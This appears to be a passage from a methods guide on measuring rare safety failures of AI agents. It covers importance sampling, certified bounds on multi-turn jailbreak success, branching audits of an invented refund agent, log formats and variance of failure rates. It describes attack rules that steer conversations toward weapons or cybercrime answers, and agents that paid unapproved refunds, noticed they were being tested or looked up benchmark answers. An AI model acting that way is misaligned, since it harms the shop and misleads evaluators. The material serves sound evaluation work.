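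The estimate is correct on average for any way of grouping, even a random one, but a bad grouping makes single runs unreliable. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the continuation was toxic about 12 times in a million. With 14,336 samples per run, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91.2% of runs. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later, gave zero in 2.9% of runs. An evaluator who got a zero from a single run with random grouping could easily conclude that toxic continuations were rarer than they are.

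In this test, the best grouping was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient. The paper also reports average errors of 1% to 4% for the better groupings, but these figures are less precise than they look. The reference value came from about a million ordinary samples, of which only about 13 were toxic, so it could easily be off by a quarter.

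These experiments used single replies. In a conversation, the evaluator could repeat the grouping after each turn. If a judge did the grouping, the evaluator wouldn't need access to the model's internals, so the method could work with hosted models. It would still need testing on a case where the evaluator already knows the failure rate.

### Reweighting skewed samples

An evaluator can also make failures more common on purpose and correct for this afterwards. This is easiest when only the choice of scenarios is skewed. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers are angry, but half the test conversations use angry customers because they cause more trouble. The refund agent fails in 12% of the conversations with angry customers and 2% of the others. The plain average is 7%, but weighting each group by its real share gives $0.05\times12\%+0.95\times2\%$, or 2.5%. This works with any model, as long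 as the evaluator knows the real shares.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to the model's own replies. The evaluator generates conversations with an altered model that fails more often, and gives each one a weight equal to its probability under the original model, $p$, divided by its probability under the altered one, $q$. With $F(\tau_i)=1$ for a failure, as before, the estimate from $k$ conversations is

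$$\hat P(F=1)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,F(\tau_i)$$

Suppose the original agent makes an improper promise in 4% of conversations and the altered one in 40%, with no other difference between them. A conversation with a promise then has a weight of 0.1. If 24 of 200 altered conversations fail, all of them after a promise, the estimated failure rate of the original agent is $24\times0.1/200$, or 1.2%.

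The altered model must be able to produce every failure that the original can. If it never writes a certain kind of harmful reply, the estimate leaves that kind out, and the evaluator can't tell from the sample that it is missing. The evaluator also needs the exact probability of each reply under both models, which usually requires access to the models' weights. If the simulated customer and the tools are the same in both cases, their probabilities cancel out.

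Angell and colleagues altered their models by adding a fixed vector to the internal activations, which made the models more willing to comply. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they mixed in the original model's token probabilities or switched back to the original model after the first part of the reply. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000.

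They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be far off for another.

Long conversations are hard for this method because the weight is a product over every token the agent writes. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens differs from 1 by a factor of about 21,000. A few conversations with huge weights can then determine the whole estimate. Yang and colleagues warn about this and try to control it by training the altered model to fail more often without moving too far from the original. After this training, their tests on a small model needed only 128 samples per estimate for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. The error at the 95th percentile was still a factor of about 16 on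 average, so the estimates can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-billion risk but are not precise enough to compare two similar agents.

Weighted samples can also become unreliable when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues generated toxic stories with two methods that skew the model towards the target, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. Both new estimates were about 60% too low because the samples contained too few of the milder stories that now counted. The estimate from splitting with weights, which always samples from the original model, stayed within 15% of the reference. This difference matters to an evaluator who expects to revise the rubric.

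### Bounding the failure rate over defined conversations

A simpler design is to decide in advance how the test conversations will vary, draw some at random and count the failures. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues did this for multi-turn attacks with C3LLM, a method they presented at ICLR 2026. For each of 68 harmful scenarios about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, they had language models write questions related to the harmful goal and kept 100. Each conversation is a sequence of five of these questions, drawn by one of four fixed rules. The first rule picks questions at random and sometimes adds a standard jailbreak text. The second and third move between questions on related subjects, and one of these must end close to the harmful goal. The fourth changes direction according to whether the target model has just refused.

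For each scenario and rule, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated an exact 95% confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic response. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the median interval under the random rule was 72% to 94%. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, it was 3% to 21% under the random rule and 20% to 47% under the rule that ended near the harmful goal. Each interval applies only to conversations drawn under its rule, so neither of Claude Sonnet 4's intervals gives its overall failure rate.

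The fourth rule shows that a test can adapt to the target model and still give a valid failure rate. Under this rule, the test reacts to refusals in the same way every time, each conversation is a new sample, and all 50 conversations count toward the rate. An auditor that rolls back and keeps its best branch meets none of these conditions.

Wang and colleagues call their bounds "certified", meaning that they are statistically guaranteed for the chosen distribution of conversations if the judge is right. In that distribution, the questions come from a fixed list, so the simulated user can react to a refusal but not to anything else in a reply. The conversations involve no tools, and each has five questions, although longer conversations raised the bounds for several models. A skilled attacker could elicit harmful answers more often than these rules do. Ordinary users would mostly elicit them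 far less often, because few ask about nerve agents at all, so the bounds can't be used to predict the failure rate in normal use.

For the refund agent, the evaluator could build a more relevant distribution from the shop's own records. Each test conversation would draw a type of complaint and an opening message according to how often they occur, and a fixed rule would set how likely the customer is to insist, mention a supervisor or give up after a refusal. If 9 of 200 such conversations fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 2% to 8%. Anyone with the same rule, simulated customer and judge can draw another 200 conversations to check the estimate.

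## Recording a run so that others can rerun or reanalyse it

A second evaluator can draw another 200 conversations in the same way only if the first evaluator recorded the rule, the prompts, the settings and the software. The evaluation software writes this record, called the log, as the test runs.

Missing details make results hard to interpret even in simple tests. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older open model with two published scores on the same multiple-choice test, 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the evaluation software, but readers could not have known that from the scores alone.

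### Three uses of a log

Other people may want to check the scores, rescore the stored conversations with a better judge, or resume a conversation from the middle. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| Use | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Checking the scores | Each conversation's identifier, scenario and verdict; the judge's model, settings, full prompt and output; errors, retries and dropped conversations |
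| Rescoring stored conversations | System prompts and tool definitions; every message, tool call and tool result; the final files and databases; model version, fingerprint and timestamps |
| Resuming from the middle | Raw requests and responses, including encrypted reasoning; sampling settings; package versions and environment image; seeds and random-number positions; the saved state at each branch point; the simulated user's or auditor's own history |

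Someone who only wants to regenerate the conversations from the start needs the settings and environment in the last row but not the saved states.

Readers can recompute a failure rate from a list of verdicts, but they can't tell whether the verdicts are right. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, therefore recommend logging the judge's input, rubric and decision. The input matters because it may differ from what the target model received, for example if the conversation was shortened for the judge. Scoring faults can be large. They cite a bug in one set of agent tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. When they read logs from τ-bench's airline tasks, they found that task errors and ambiguities had understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed in all five attempts.

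Rescoring a run requires a record of the environment's state as well as the conversation. Suppose the shop decides that its $100 limit applies to each customer rather than each order. A new judge can apply this rule to the old conversations only if the log contains the whole refund table, not just the total for the order under test.

Error messages belong in the log too. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, error messages contained a file path that included the word "benchmark", which showed the model that it was being tested. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that researchers discovered this only later.

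Resuming a conversation requires a saved state, which most logs don't include. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation framework, can save checkpoints during a run. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, a checkpoint holds the agent's messages, chosen directories and the event history, but not the memory of running programs. UK AISI designed checkpointing for crash recovery, so the defaults don't suit branching. By default, Inspect saves a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens, resumes from the latest one, and deletes them all when the evaluation succeeds. An evaluator who wants to branch later has to save a checkpoint at every turn, turn off deletion, and write extra code to start from an earlier turn. The agent's code can also register extra variables to save, such as the position of a random-number generator.

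### Fields that are easy to get wrong

A log can have an entry for every field and still mislead someone who tries to repeat the run. These entries need particular care:

- **Model name.** The log should contain the name in the request, the name in the response and any fingerprint for every reply, not just the first.
- **Settings.** A raw request doesn't show whether a gateway ignored the temperature, so the log should also name the gateway.
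- **System prompt.** The full text that the model received is more useful than a template with gaps for the customer's name and order.
- **Environment image.** A name such as "shop-test:latest" can point to different contents next month, so the log needs a hash of the image.
- **Code version.** A commit identifier refers to one saved version of the code. It is misleading if somebody had edited the files without saving a new version, so Inspect also records whether there were such changes.
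- **Changes during the run.** Inspect lets an operator change some settings partway through. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log lists these changes separately from the starting settings, so a reader has to combine the two.
- **Timestamps.** Exact times let readers check later whether a conversation fell within a fault that the provider has since announced.

Raw requests take up the most space, because each one repeats the whole history. Over 20 turns, the requests contain 400 messages in total, although the conversation has only 40. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for errors and the first few calls to each model, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Those records would probably miss a fault that begins at turn 12, or hidden tags that appear only when the software reloads a stored conversation. Inspect has an option to keep every call, and storage is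 less of an obstacle than it was. Newer versions save repeated messages only once and compress the files better, which together made typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

Inspect's event log cuts the input and output of commands in the test environment to 100 lines, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*. If evaluators later rerun those commands and compare the results with the log, they will miss any difference after line 100 unless the original run also recorded a hash of the full output.

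### The branch record

The record of a run with branches needs a few more fields. In the invented example below, an auditor plays the customer in the refund test. Both branches share turns 1 to 4. In the first branch, the auditor claims that a supervisor has agreed, and the agent offers to open a ticket. The auditor then rolls back to the end of turn 4 and asks for two smaller payments instead.

| Field | First branch | Second branch |
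|---|---|---|
| Branch identifier | 17-A | 17-B |
| Parent conversation | 17 | 17 |
| Last shared turn | 4 | 4 |
| Reason for branching | First attempt | Agent offered a ticket in 17-A |
| New customer message | Claims a supervisor agreed | Asks for two payments of $90 |
| Branches the auditor had seen | None | 17-A |
| Hash of the saved state | 9f3c | 9f3c |
| Seed | From "17-A" and the turn number | From "17-B" and the turn number |
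| Why it ended | Auditor rolled back | Customer said goodbye |
| Refunds in the database | $0 | $180, no approval |
| Verdict | No failure before the rollback | Failure |
| In the final conversation | No | Yes |
| Counted in the analysis | Yes | Yes |

If the log contained only 17-B, the agent would seem to have failed on the auditor's first attempt. The full record shows that the agent failed in one of two attempts, and that the auditor already knew what hadn't worked when starting 17-B.

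The parent identifier shows that the branches share their first four turns and aren't independent conversations. Matching hashes show that both branches started from the same saved state, at least for the parts of the state that the hash covers. The field name should make clear whether "branch turn" means the last shared turn or the first different one.

The reason for branching affects how an analyst should treat the result. An analyst learns little about the agent from a branch made because the server crashed, but more from one made because the agent refused. In an experiment, the reason might be "unedited control" or "supervisor claim removed".

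The record has one field for whether the auditor abandoned a branch and another for whether the analyst excluded it. A single field called "kept" would be ambiguous, because an auditor can abandon a branch that still belongs in the count of attempts, and an analyst can exclude a branch that the auditor completed.

### What existing formats capture

Inspect writes a detailed log of a single run. Every Eval Ever, from the EvalEval research coalition, is a shared format for results from any evaluation software, with a public database covering 22,235 models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these results with information about each benchmark and model for people to read. Mahale's traceability specification lists what a log must contain for anyone to work out which step caused an outcome. OpenTelemetry, a general standard for tracing software, also has conventions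 for calls to generative AI models.

| Format | Main contents | Support for branches |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Settings, messages, model and tool calls, scores, errors | Stores the fork point and the discarded path, but has no standard field for the reason |
| Every Eval Ever | Source, model, settings and scores, with an optional file of individual conversations | Stores a conversation as one list of messages, so each branch needs its own entry and a link to its parent |
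| Evaluation Cards | Published scores, with their source and missing details | None at the level of conversations, since the smallest unit is a metric |
| Mahale's specification | Requirements for a log, not a file format | Requires a link to the preceding step and allows "branch" as a type of step, but has no field for the reason or for whether the branch was kept |
| OpenTelemetry | Operations, their timing and which operation contains which | Links operations to the ones that contain them, which is a different relationship |

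Inspect's structure for branches suits an auditor that gives up on one attempt and tries another. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* explains that the structure stores the event where the paths diverged and everything on the discarded path. It is less suitable for comparing 50 edited branches with 50 unedited ones, because none of them is a discarded attempt. An evaluator can instead save each branch as a separate conversation and record in its metadata the conversation it branched from, the last turn they share and the reason for branching.

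Petri originally stored a transcript as a list of edits, such as adding a message or rolling back to an earlier one. Software could rebuild from it either the final history or the full history with the forks marked. The list also preserved the order in which the auditor tried things.

In OpenTelemetry and in Inspect's event log, an operation's "parent" is the larger operation that contains it, such as the agent run in which a tool call was made. Two branches can have the same parent in this sense without any record that they share four turns. Anyone using OpenTelemetry for an evaluation should also check that it records the text of messages, not only their timing.

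Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records and leaves unknown settings blank instead of filling in a default. This lets it include results from old papers, but a valid record may lack most of the information needed for a rerun. It has a converter for Inspect logs, and evaluators who use the converter should check whether it preserves the branches.

Reuel and colleagues used Evaluation Cards to examine about 102,000 published results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for reproduction. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developers gave none of these settings and the outside groups gave 16.6% of them. These figures cover only public records, and some developers probably have much better private logs, but outsiders can't use those. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark,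 all the results came from one source, so outsiders couldn't compare them with anyone else's.

Mahale's specification has the strictest requirements for replay. Each random draw needs its own key, like the per-turn seeds described earlier. Including these keys takes no extra work at the design stage, but adding them later is impossible. Each tool must specify whether repeating a call is safe, so that replay software doesn't send a real payment twice. The log must also contain the probabilities from which the model's tokens were drawn. This is the most demanding requirement, and many hosted models don't provide these probabilities.

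One of Mahale's requirements is that a fixed rule, with no model call, determines the outcome, because a model's inconsistency would add noise to every measured effect. This would exclude most multi-turn safety tests. An evaluator who needs a model as judge can at least save the judge's inputs so that others can measure this noise. Mahale derived the requirements from theory, and nobody has yet tried to comply with them.

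### Failed and dropped runs

Suppose an evaluator starts 400 refund conversations, 40 of them hit a time limit, and 18 of the other 360 end in failure. The reported failure rate is 5%. If none of the 40 would have failed, the true rate in this sample is 4.5%, and if all of them would have, it is 14.5%. The true rate could be near the upper figure because a time limit mostly cuts off long conversations, in which the customer has had the most chances to pressure the agent into failing.

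The log should therefore include every conversation that started and the reason it stopped. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs in their worked example, which checked whether a hacking test was working properly. In a safety test, however, unfinished transcripts are worth keeping because they can still show a violation, such as an agent breaking the rule by paying out $180 before the server crashed.

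Retries can also change the result. If the provider's safety filter blocks a reply and the software treats the block as a technical error, it may resend the request until a reply gets through. The target model then has several chances to produce a harmful reply where a customer would have seen an error message. The Inspect framework records retried errors for each conversation, as well as fallbacks, in which a different model answered. Evaluators should exclude conversations with fallbacks or report them separately if the claim is about the target model alone.

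When someone retries a whole evaluation, Inspect writes a new log and copies in the conversations that had already finished, so an analyst who combines the old and new logs will count those conversations twice. The new log may also contain conversations from different days, and the provider may have changed the model in between.

A log marked "success" can contain unfinished conversations. After a crash, Inspect can treat the interrupted conversations as ended by the operator and mark the recovered log as successful. Readers should therefore compare the number of conversations planned with the number completed and scored.

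It is better to mark an invalid conversation, such as one where the database never loaded, than to delete it. Inspect stores the time it was marked and has fields for who marked it and why. A report on the refund test could then list 400 conversations started, 6 invalid because of database errors, and 40 that hit the time limit, with separate counts for each agent.

### What official documents ask for

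None of the official documents covers a branching safety test in detail. NIST, the US standards institute, announced a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. A separate document, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistics. In July 2026, an international guide that builds on AI 800-2 still linked to the draft.

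Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the NIST draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages, and describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a precondition for evaluating an agent's safety. When they read τ-bench transcripts, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the final scores did not reveal.

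The international guide is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from a group of ten members that includes the UK, the US and the European Union. It has the most specific advice on logging:

- keep full logs of the target model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment
- keep the judge's logs as well
- record the model version, provider, code version and all settings
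- label each run as debugging, development or final

The labels make it harder to run a test several times and present the most convenient result as the only one.

The Network's guide excludes agentic tests and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The refund test is both. The Network notes that many of the practices still apply to agentic tests. The logging advice clearly does, but the guide doesn't cover saved states or branches.

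The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a stronger requirement. Under Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter, as the Network summarises it, model evaluations must demonstrate reproducibility as well as internal validity (the test measures what it is supposed to) and external validity (the result holds outside the test). A log that only lets others count the verdicts again would be weak evidence of reproducibility. A log detailed enough to regenerate the conversations, together with a second set of results, would be much stronger evidence.

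### Releasing transcripts

A full log may contain customers' personal data, instructions for causing harm, or the test itself, which agents could then look up. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs, and others that opened a benchmark's dataset on the website hosting it. A model trained on published safety transcripts might also learn to recognise the scenarios and behave well only in them.

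Kirgis and colleagues recommend releasing logs by default, with controlled access. This seems right for most agent tests, but evaluators who can't release everything have other options.

| What the evaluator releases | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Verdicts, scenario numbers and branch fields, without any text | Recompute rates and their uncertainty, but not check the verdicts |
| Transcripts with personal details replaced | Rescore most conversations |
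| Full transcripts for a random sample of scenarios | Check the judge and the test set-up, while the other scenarios stay secret |
| Full logs for approved researchers | Rescore everything, and resume conversations where the model and saved states are available |

The sample of transcripts has to be random, because an evaluator who picks them can leave out the embarrassing ones. Controlled access has limits too, since a model's encrypted reasoning may not be usable from another account.

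Removing personal data can make a conversation impossible to follow or replay. If the evaluator blacks out an order number in the customer's message but not in the tool call, readers can't tell whether the agent looked up the right order. The evaluator can avoid this by giving each real name or number its own invented replacement and using it consistently in the messages, tool calls and database. Anyone who replays the conversation will still be using an edited history, though.

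Saved states need a separate check because they can contain files that never appeared in the conversation. One of Inspect's two methods for saving checkpoints stores these files unencrypted. Raw requests can also contain passwords or access keys that the software needed but the model never saw.

An evaluator who has to keep a log private can still publish a hash of it on the day of the test. An auditor who gets access a year later can recompute the hash, and a match shows that nobody has changed the log since. For a short record, such as a single verdict, the evaluator should add a long random string before computing the hash. Otherwise anyone could compute the hashes of "pass" and "fail" and see which one matches.

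## How many conversations to run and how to report uncertainty

A good log records which outcomes came from the same scenario and which share a prefix. An evaluator needs this to work out how precise a failure rate is, because outcomes with a shared history tend to agree. A thousand of them may hold no more information than a hundred separate conversations.

### The variance of a failure rate

Suppose the evaluator draws $S$ refund scenarios at random from a large collection and runs $R$ independent conversations from each. Each conversation has 20 turns and splits after turn 10 into $B$ branches, each with new random numbers. Let $F_{srb}$ be 1 if branch $b$ of conversation $r$ in scenario $s$ fails, and 0 if it passes.

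Write $\mu$ for the failure rate over all scenarios, $\theta_s$ for the rate in scenario $s$, and $\varphi_{sr}$ for the rate among all the endings that could follow the first ten turns of conversation $r$. Then

$$F_{srb}=\mu+(\theta_s-\mu)+(\varphi_{sr}-\theta_s)+(F_{srb}-\varphi_{sr})$$

The three brackets are the difficulty of the scenario, the luck of the first ten turns and the luck of the ending. Each one averages zero whatever the earlier ones turned out to be, so they are uncorrelated and their variances $v_s$, $v_r$ and $v_b$ add up. The reported rate averages over $S$ scenarios, $SR$ openings and $SRB$ endings, and averaging $n$ independent terms divides their variance by $n$. Therefore

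$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{v_s}{S}+\frac{v_r}{SR}+\frac{v_b}{SRB}$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The formula is valid only if the branch point is fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply when an auditor chooses where to branch while searching for failures.

Take $v_s=0.04$, $v_r=0.06$ and $v_b=0.06$. For yes-or-no outcomes the three add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, here 0.16, which fits a failure rate of 20%. The value of $v_s$ means that the scenarios' own failure rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 50 scenarios, two conversations each and ten branches each, the variance is

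$$\frac{0.04}{50}+\frac{0.06}{100}+\frac{0.06}{1000}=0.00146$$

and the standard error is 3.8 points. An analyst who treated all 1,000 outcomes as independent would get $\sqrt{0.16/1000}$, or 1.3 points. The 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would then run from 17.5% to 22.5%, when it should run from 12.5% to 27.5%. These 1,000 outcomes are worth about 110 independent ones.

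| Scenarios | Conversations per scenario | Branches per conversation | Outcomes | Standard error, new scenarios | Standard error, these scenarios only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | not measurable from one run each |

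Going from one branch per conversation to ten adds 900 outcomes but lowers the standard error only from 4.5 to 3.8 points. Collecting the same 1,000 outcomes from separate conversations, with one branch each, lowers it to 3.0. With 50 scenarios, the standard error cannot fall below 2.8 points, however many conversations the evaluator runs.

A branch takes fewer turns than a whole conversation, but in this example full conversations give a more precise estimate for the same number of turns. The design with ten branches takes 11,000 turns, which is enough to run 11 full conversations per scenario and get a standard error of 3.2 points. If an opening takes $c_p$ turns and an ending takes $c_e$, the most efficient number of branches is about $\sqrt{v_b c_p/(v_r c_e)}$, which is 1 here. Branching is still the right design for a question about a particular prefix.

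The last column applies to claims about only the scenarios in the test. If the 50 scenarios are the shop's complete list of refund problems, for example, they are not a sample, so the term $v_s/S$ disappears and the standard error of the 20-conversation design falls from 3.0 points to 1.1. Both figures come from the same data, so a report that gives one of them has to state which claim it applies to.

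### Choosing the numbers

The evaluator in this example needs 400 scenarios with one conversation each, or 250 with two, to get a standard error of 2 points over new scenarios. A hundred scenarios would not be enough, however many conversations the evaluator ran on each. One conversation per scenario is the most efficient design, but it can't separate unstable behaviour from difficult scenarios, so I would run at least two if the scenarios are available.

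The three variances have to come from a pilot, such as 20 scenarios with four conversations each and three branches per conversation. The evaluator works upwards from the branches:

1. Estimate $v_b$ as the average variance among branches of the same conversation.
2. Average the branches of each conversation, take the variance of these averages within each scenario, and subtract $v_b/B$. This gives $v_r$.
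3. Average everything in each scenario, take the variance of the scenario averages, and subtract $v_r/R$ and $v_b/(RB)$. This gives $v_s$.

Each variance should use a denominator of one less than the number of values. A small pilot can produce a negative estimate, which the evaluator should read as close to zero. Twenty scenarios give only a rough estimate of $v_s$, so the evaluator should check whether the plan still works if $v_s$ is 50% larger.

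### Prediction noise, data noise and pairing

Two terms from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) make published error bars easier to read. Prediction noise is the variation that arises because a model answers the same question differently each time. Data noise comes from which questions were sampled. In the refund test without branches, prediction noise is $v_r+v_b$ and data noise is $v_s$.

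Data noise remains even if a model's output never varies. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Each would get the same score again on the same questions, but a new set of 100 would typically move either score by about 5 points, so the 2-point gap doesn't show that the second model is better. The repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, described earlier, measured only prediction noise because every run used the same 500 tasks.

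Someone who wants the prediction noise should calculate it from the results on each question. The common shortcut is to run the whole test five times and take the standard deviation of the five totals. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, Wang finds that the shortcut's estimate has about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate.

A comparison of two agents is more precise if both face the same scenarios, because a hard scenario then counts against both. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two agents' failure rates across scenarios, and suppose both have the variances above and one branch per conversation. The variance of the difference is

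$$\frac{2v_s(1-\rho)}{S}+\frac{2(v_r+v_b)}{SR}$$

With $\rho=0.9$, 50 scenarios and 20 conversations per scenario for each agent, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points if the agents share the same scenarios and 4.3 if each has its own 50. With only two conversations per scenario, pairing helps much less, lowering the standard error from 6.3 to 5.1, because most of the remaining variance is prediction noise.

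Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, follow the same pattern. For typical models that solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison detects a difference of 11 points at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. If that also holds for conversations, repeating them helps more when comparing two agents than when estimating one agent's failure rate. However, all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the method doesn't account for groups of related questions. To find the standard error of the mean difference in a paired refund test, the evaluator subtracts one agent's failure rate from the other's in each scenario, then divides the standard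 deviation of the 50 differences by $\sqrt{50}$.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{v_s}{v_s+v_r+v_b}$$

The intraclass correlation is 0.25 in the running example. At 1, each scenario ends the same way every time it is run, so repeating it adds no information. At 0, all scenarios are equally risky, and a repeat is as informative as a new scenario.

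*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured the ICC with 64 attempts per question on GAIA, a set of research tasks that need tools. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.30 and GPT-5 had 0.63. On the two easier levels, values ranged from 0.56 to 0.77. On FRAMES, where a model has to combine facts from several documents, eight configurations had values between 0.50 and 0.74.

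The same study shows how much an interval can shrink when the calculation ignores that attempts are grouped by question. One of its formulas divides by the total number of attempts, as though all were independent. For GPT-5 on the hardest level, with 26 questions and 64 attempts each, that formula gives 44.2% plus or minus 2.4 points. The study instead reports an interval of 28.1% to 60.4%, about 16 points each way. This agrees with its other formula, which keeps the variance between questions separate.

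Estimates from few attempts tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, two attempts per question gave 0.43 and 64 attempts gave 0.30, because the spread of two-attempt averages still includes much of the noise within each question. The subtractions in the pilot procedure above remove that noise.

The study also recommends trusting an accuracy gain between agents only if the ICC rises too, which seems wrong to me as a general rule. The ICC depends partly on how much results differ between scenarios, so it can fall because an agent has improved on the hard scenarios and now does about equally well on all of them. An agent that fails 1% of the time in every scenario has an ICC of zero, but for a safety test it is better than an agent that always fails in a fifth of the scenarios.

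### Calculating the interval

An evaluator can get the standard error for new scenarios without estimating any variance components, by averaging all outcomes in each scenario and dividing the standard deviation of the averages by $\sqrt S$. Resampling by whole scenario does the same job and also handles more complicated statistics:

1. Draw 50 scenarios at random from the 50 in the test, with repeats.
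2. For each one drawn, take all its conversations and branches together.
3. Compute the failure rate, or the difference between two agents.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and use the range that holds the middle 95% of results.

Resampling single outcomes would give the incorrect 1.3 points again. If the 50 scenarios are ten stories, each worded five ways, the evaluator should resample whole stories. With only ten stories, the interval will tend to be too narrow.

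For a claim about the 50 scenarios alone, the evaluator keeps all 50 and resamples the conversations within each, along with their branches. This method needs a fair number of conversations per scenario. With two per scenario, resampling recovers only half of the variance, so the formula is safer.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. NIST's overview of the report, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second.

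Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for the second kind of claim. For the refund test without branches, such a model is

$$\log\frac{P(F_{sr}=1)}{1-P(F_{sr}=1)}=\beta+u_s,\qquad u_s\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $u_s$ measures how much riskier or safer scenario $s$ is than a typical one, and the software estimates $\beta$ and $\sigma$ from all scenarios at once. With branches, each conversation also needs its own term. In tests of 22 models on three question sets, this approach gave estimates similar to those from plain averaging, but with more precise intervals.

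The statistical model can also separate inconsistency from difficulty. NIST compares two groups of questions, word problems about small tables and questions about logical fallacies, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Results on the word problems varied more from question to question, but less across repeated attempts at the same question.

The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, mainly that the $u_s$ follow a bell curve. With three failures in the whole test, there is almost nothing to estimate $\sigma$ from, so the interval will reflect the assumption more than the data. Another common mistake is to convert $\beta$ back to a percentage and treat it as the average failure rate over scenarios, when it is the rate in a typical scenario. With $\beta=-3$ and $\sigma=2$, the typical scenario fails about 5% of the time, but the average is about 13%.

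### Repeats matter most in unstable scenarios

Some scenarios always end the same way, so repeating them is mostly wasted effort. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026), a benchmark that tests coding assistants with simulated users, paired 16 scenarios with two kinds of user each and ran one model five times on each of the 32 combinations. The model passed the formal checks in all five runs on 15 combinations, failed in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

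The benchmark's overall quality score barely reflected this. It averages the formal checks with five scores from a judge, and its standard deviation over the five runs was 0.94 on a scale of 100. Podivilov and colleagues take that as a sign that the compact design is stable. But the pass counts imply a standard error of about 6 percentage points for the formal pass rate in a single run, even if the result is meant to apply only to those 32 combinations. A safety evaluator who cares about one rule should look at the variation in that rule's failure rate.

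Running each scenario twice and then repeating only those with mixed results can bias the failure rate. A scenario with a 10% chance of failure passes both runs 81% of the time, and the evaluator then records 0%. If the two results differ, the evaluator adds eight more runs, which on average pulls the estimate down from 50% towards 10%. The recorded rate for this scenario averages about 4%. The evaluator can avoid the bias by using the first runs only to decide how many repeats each scenario gets, and computing the rate from new runs. Every scenario needs some new runs, including those that looked stable, and every scenario should have the same weight in the final average.

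### pass@k and pass^k

If scenario $s$ passes with probability $p_s$, the chance of at least one pass in $k$ attempts (pass@k) and the chance that all $k$ pass (pass^k), averaged over scenarios, are

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1S\sum_s\big[1-(1-p_s)^k\big],\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=\frac1S\sum_s p_s^k$$

From $n$ conversations in a scenario, $c$ of which passed, the unbiased estimates are $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ and $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The evaluator then averages them over scenarios.

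In the AgentLens repeats, the average pass rate was 72.5%, but pass@5 was 97% and pass^5 was 47%. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) found a similar gap on a larger scale. Gupta and colleagues asked a company's documentation assistant 739 questions ten times each. The assistant retrieved the right page in 61.5% of runs, at least once for 69.4% of questions, and every time for 50.9%.

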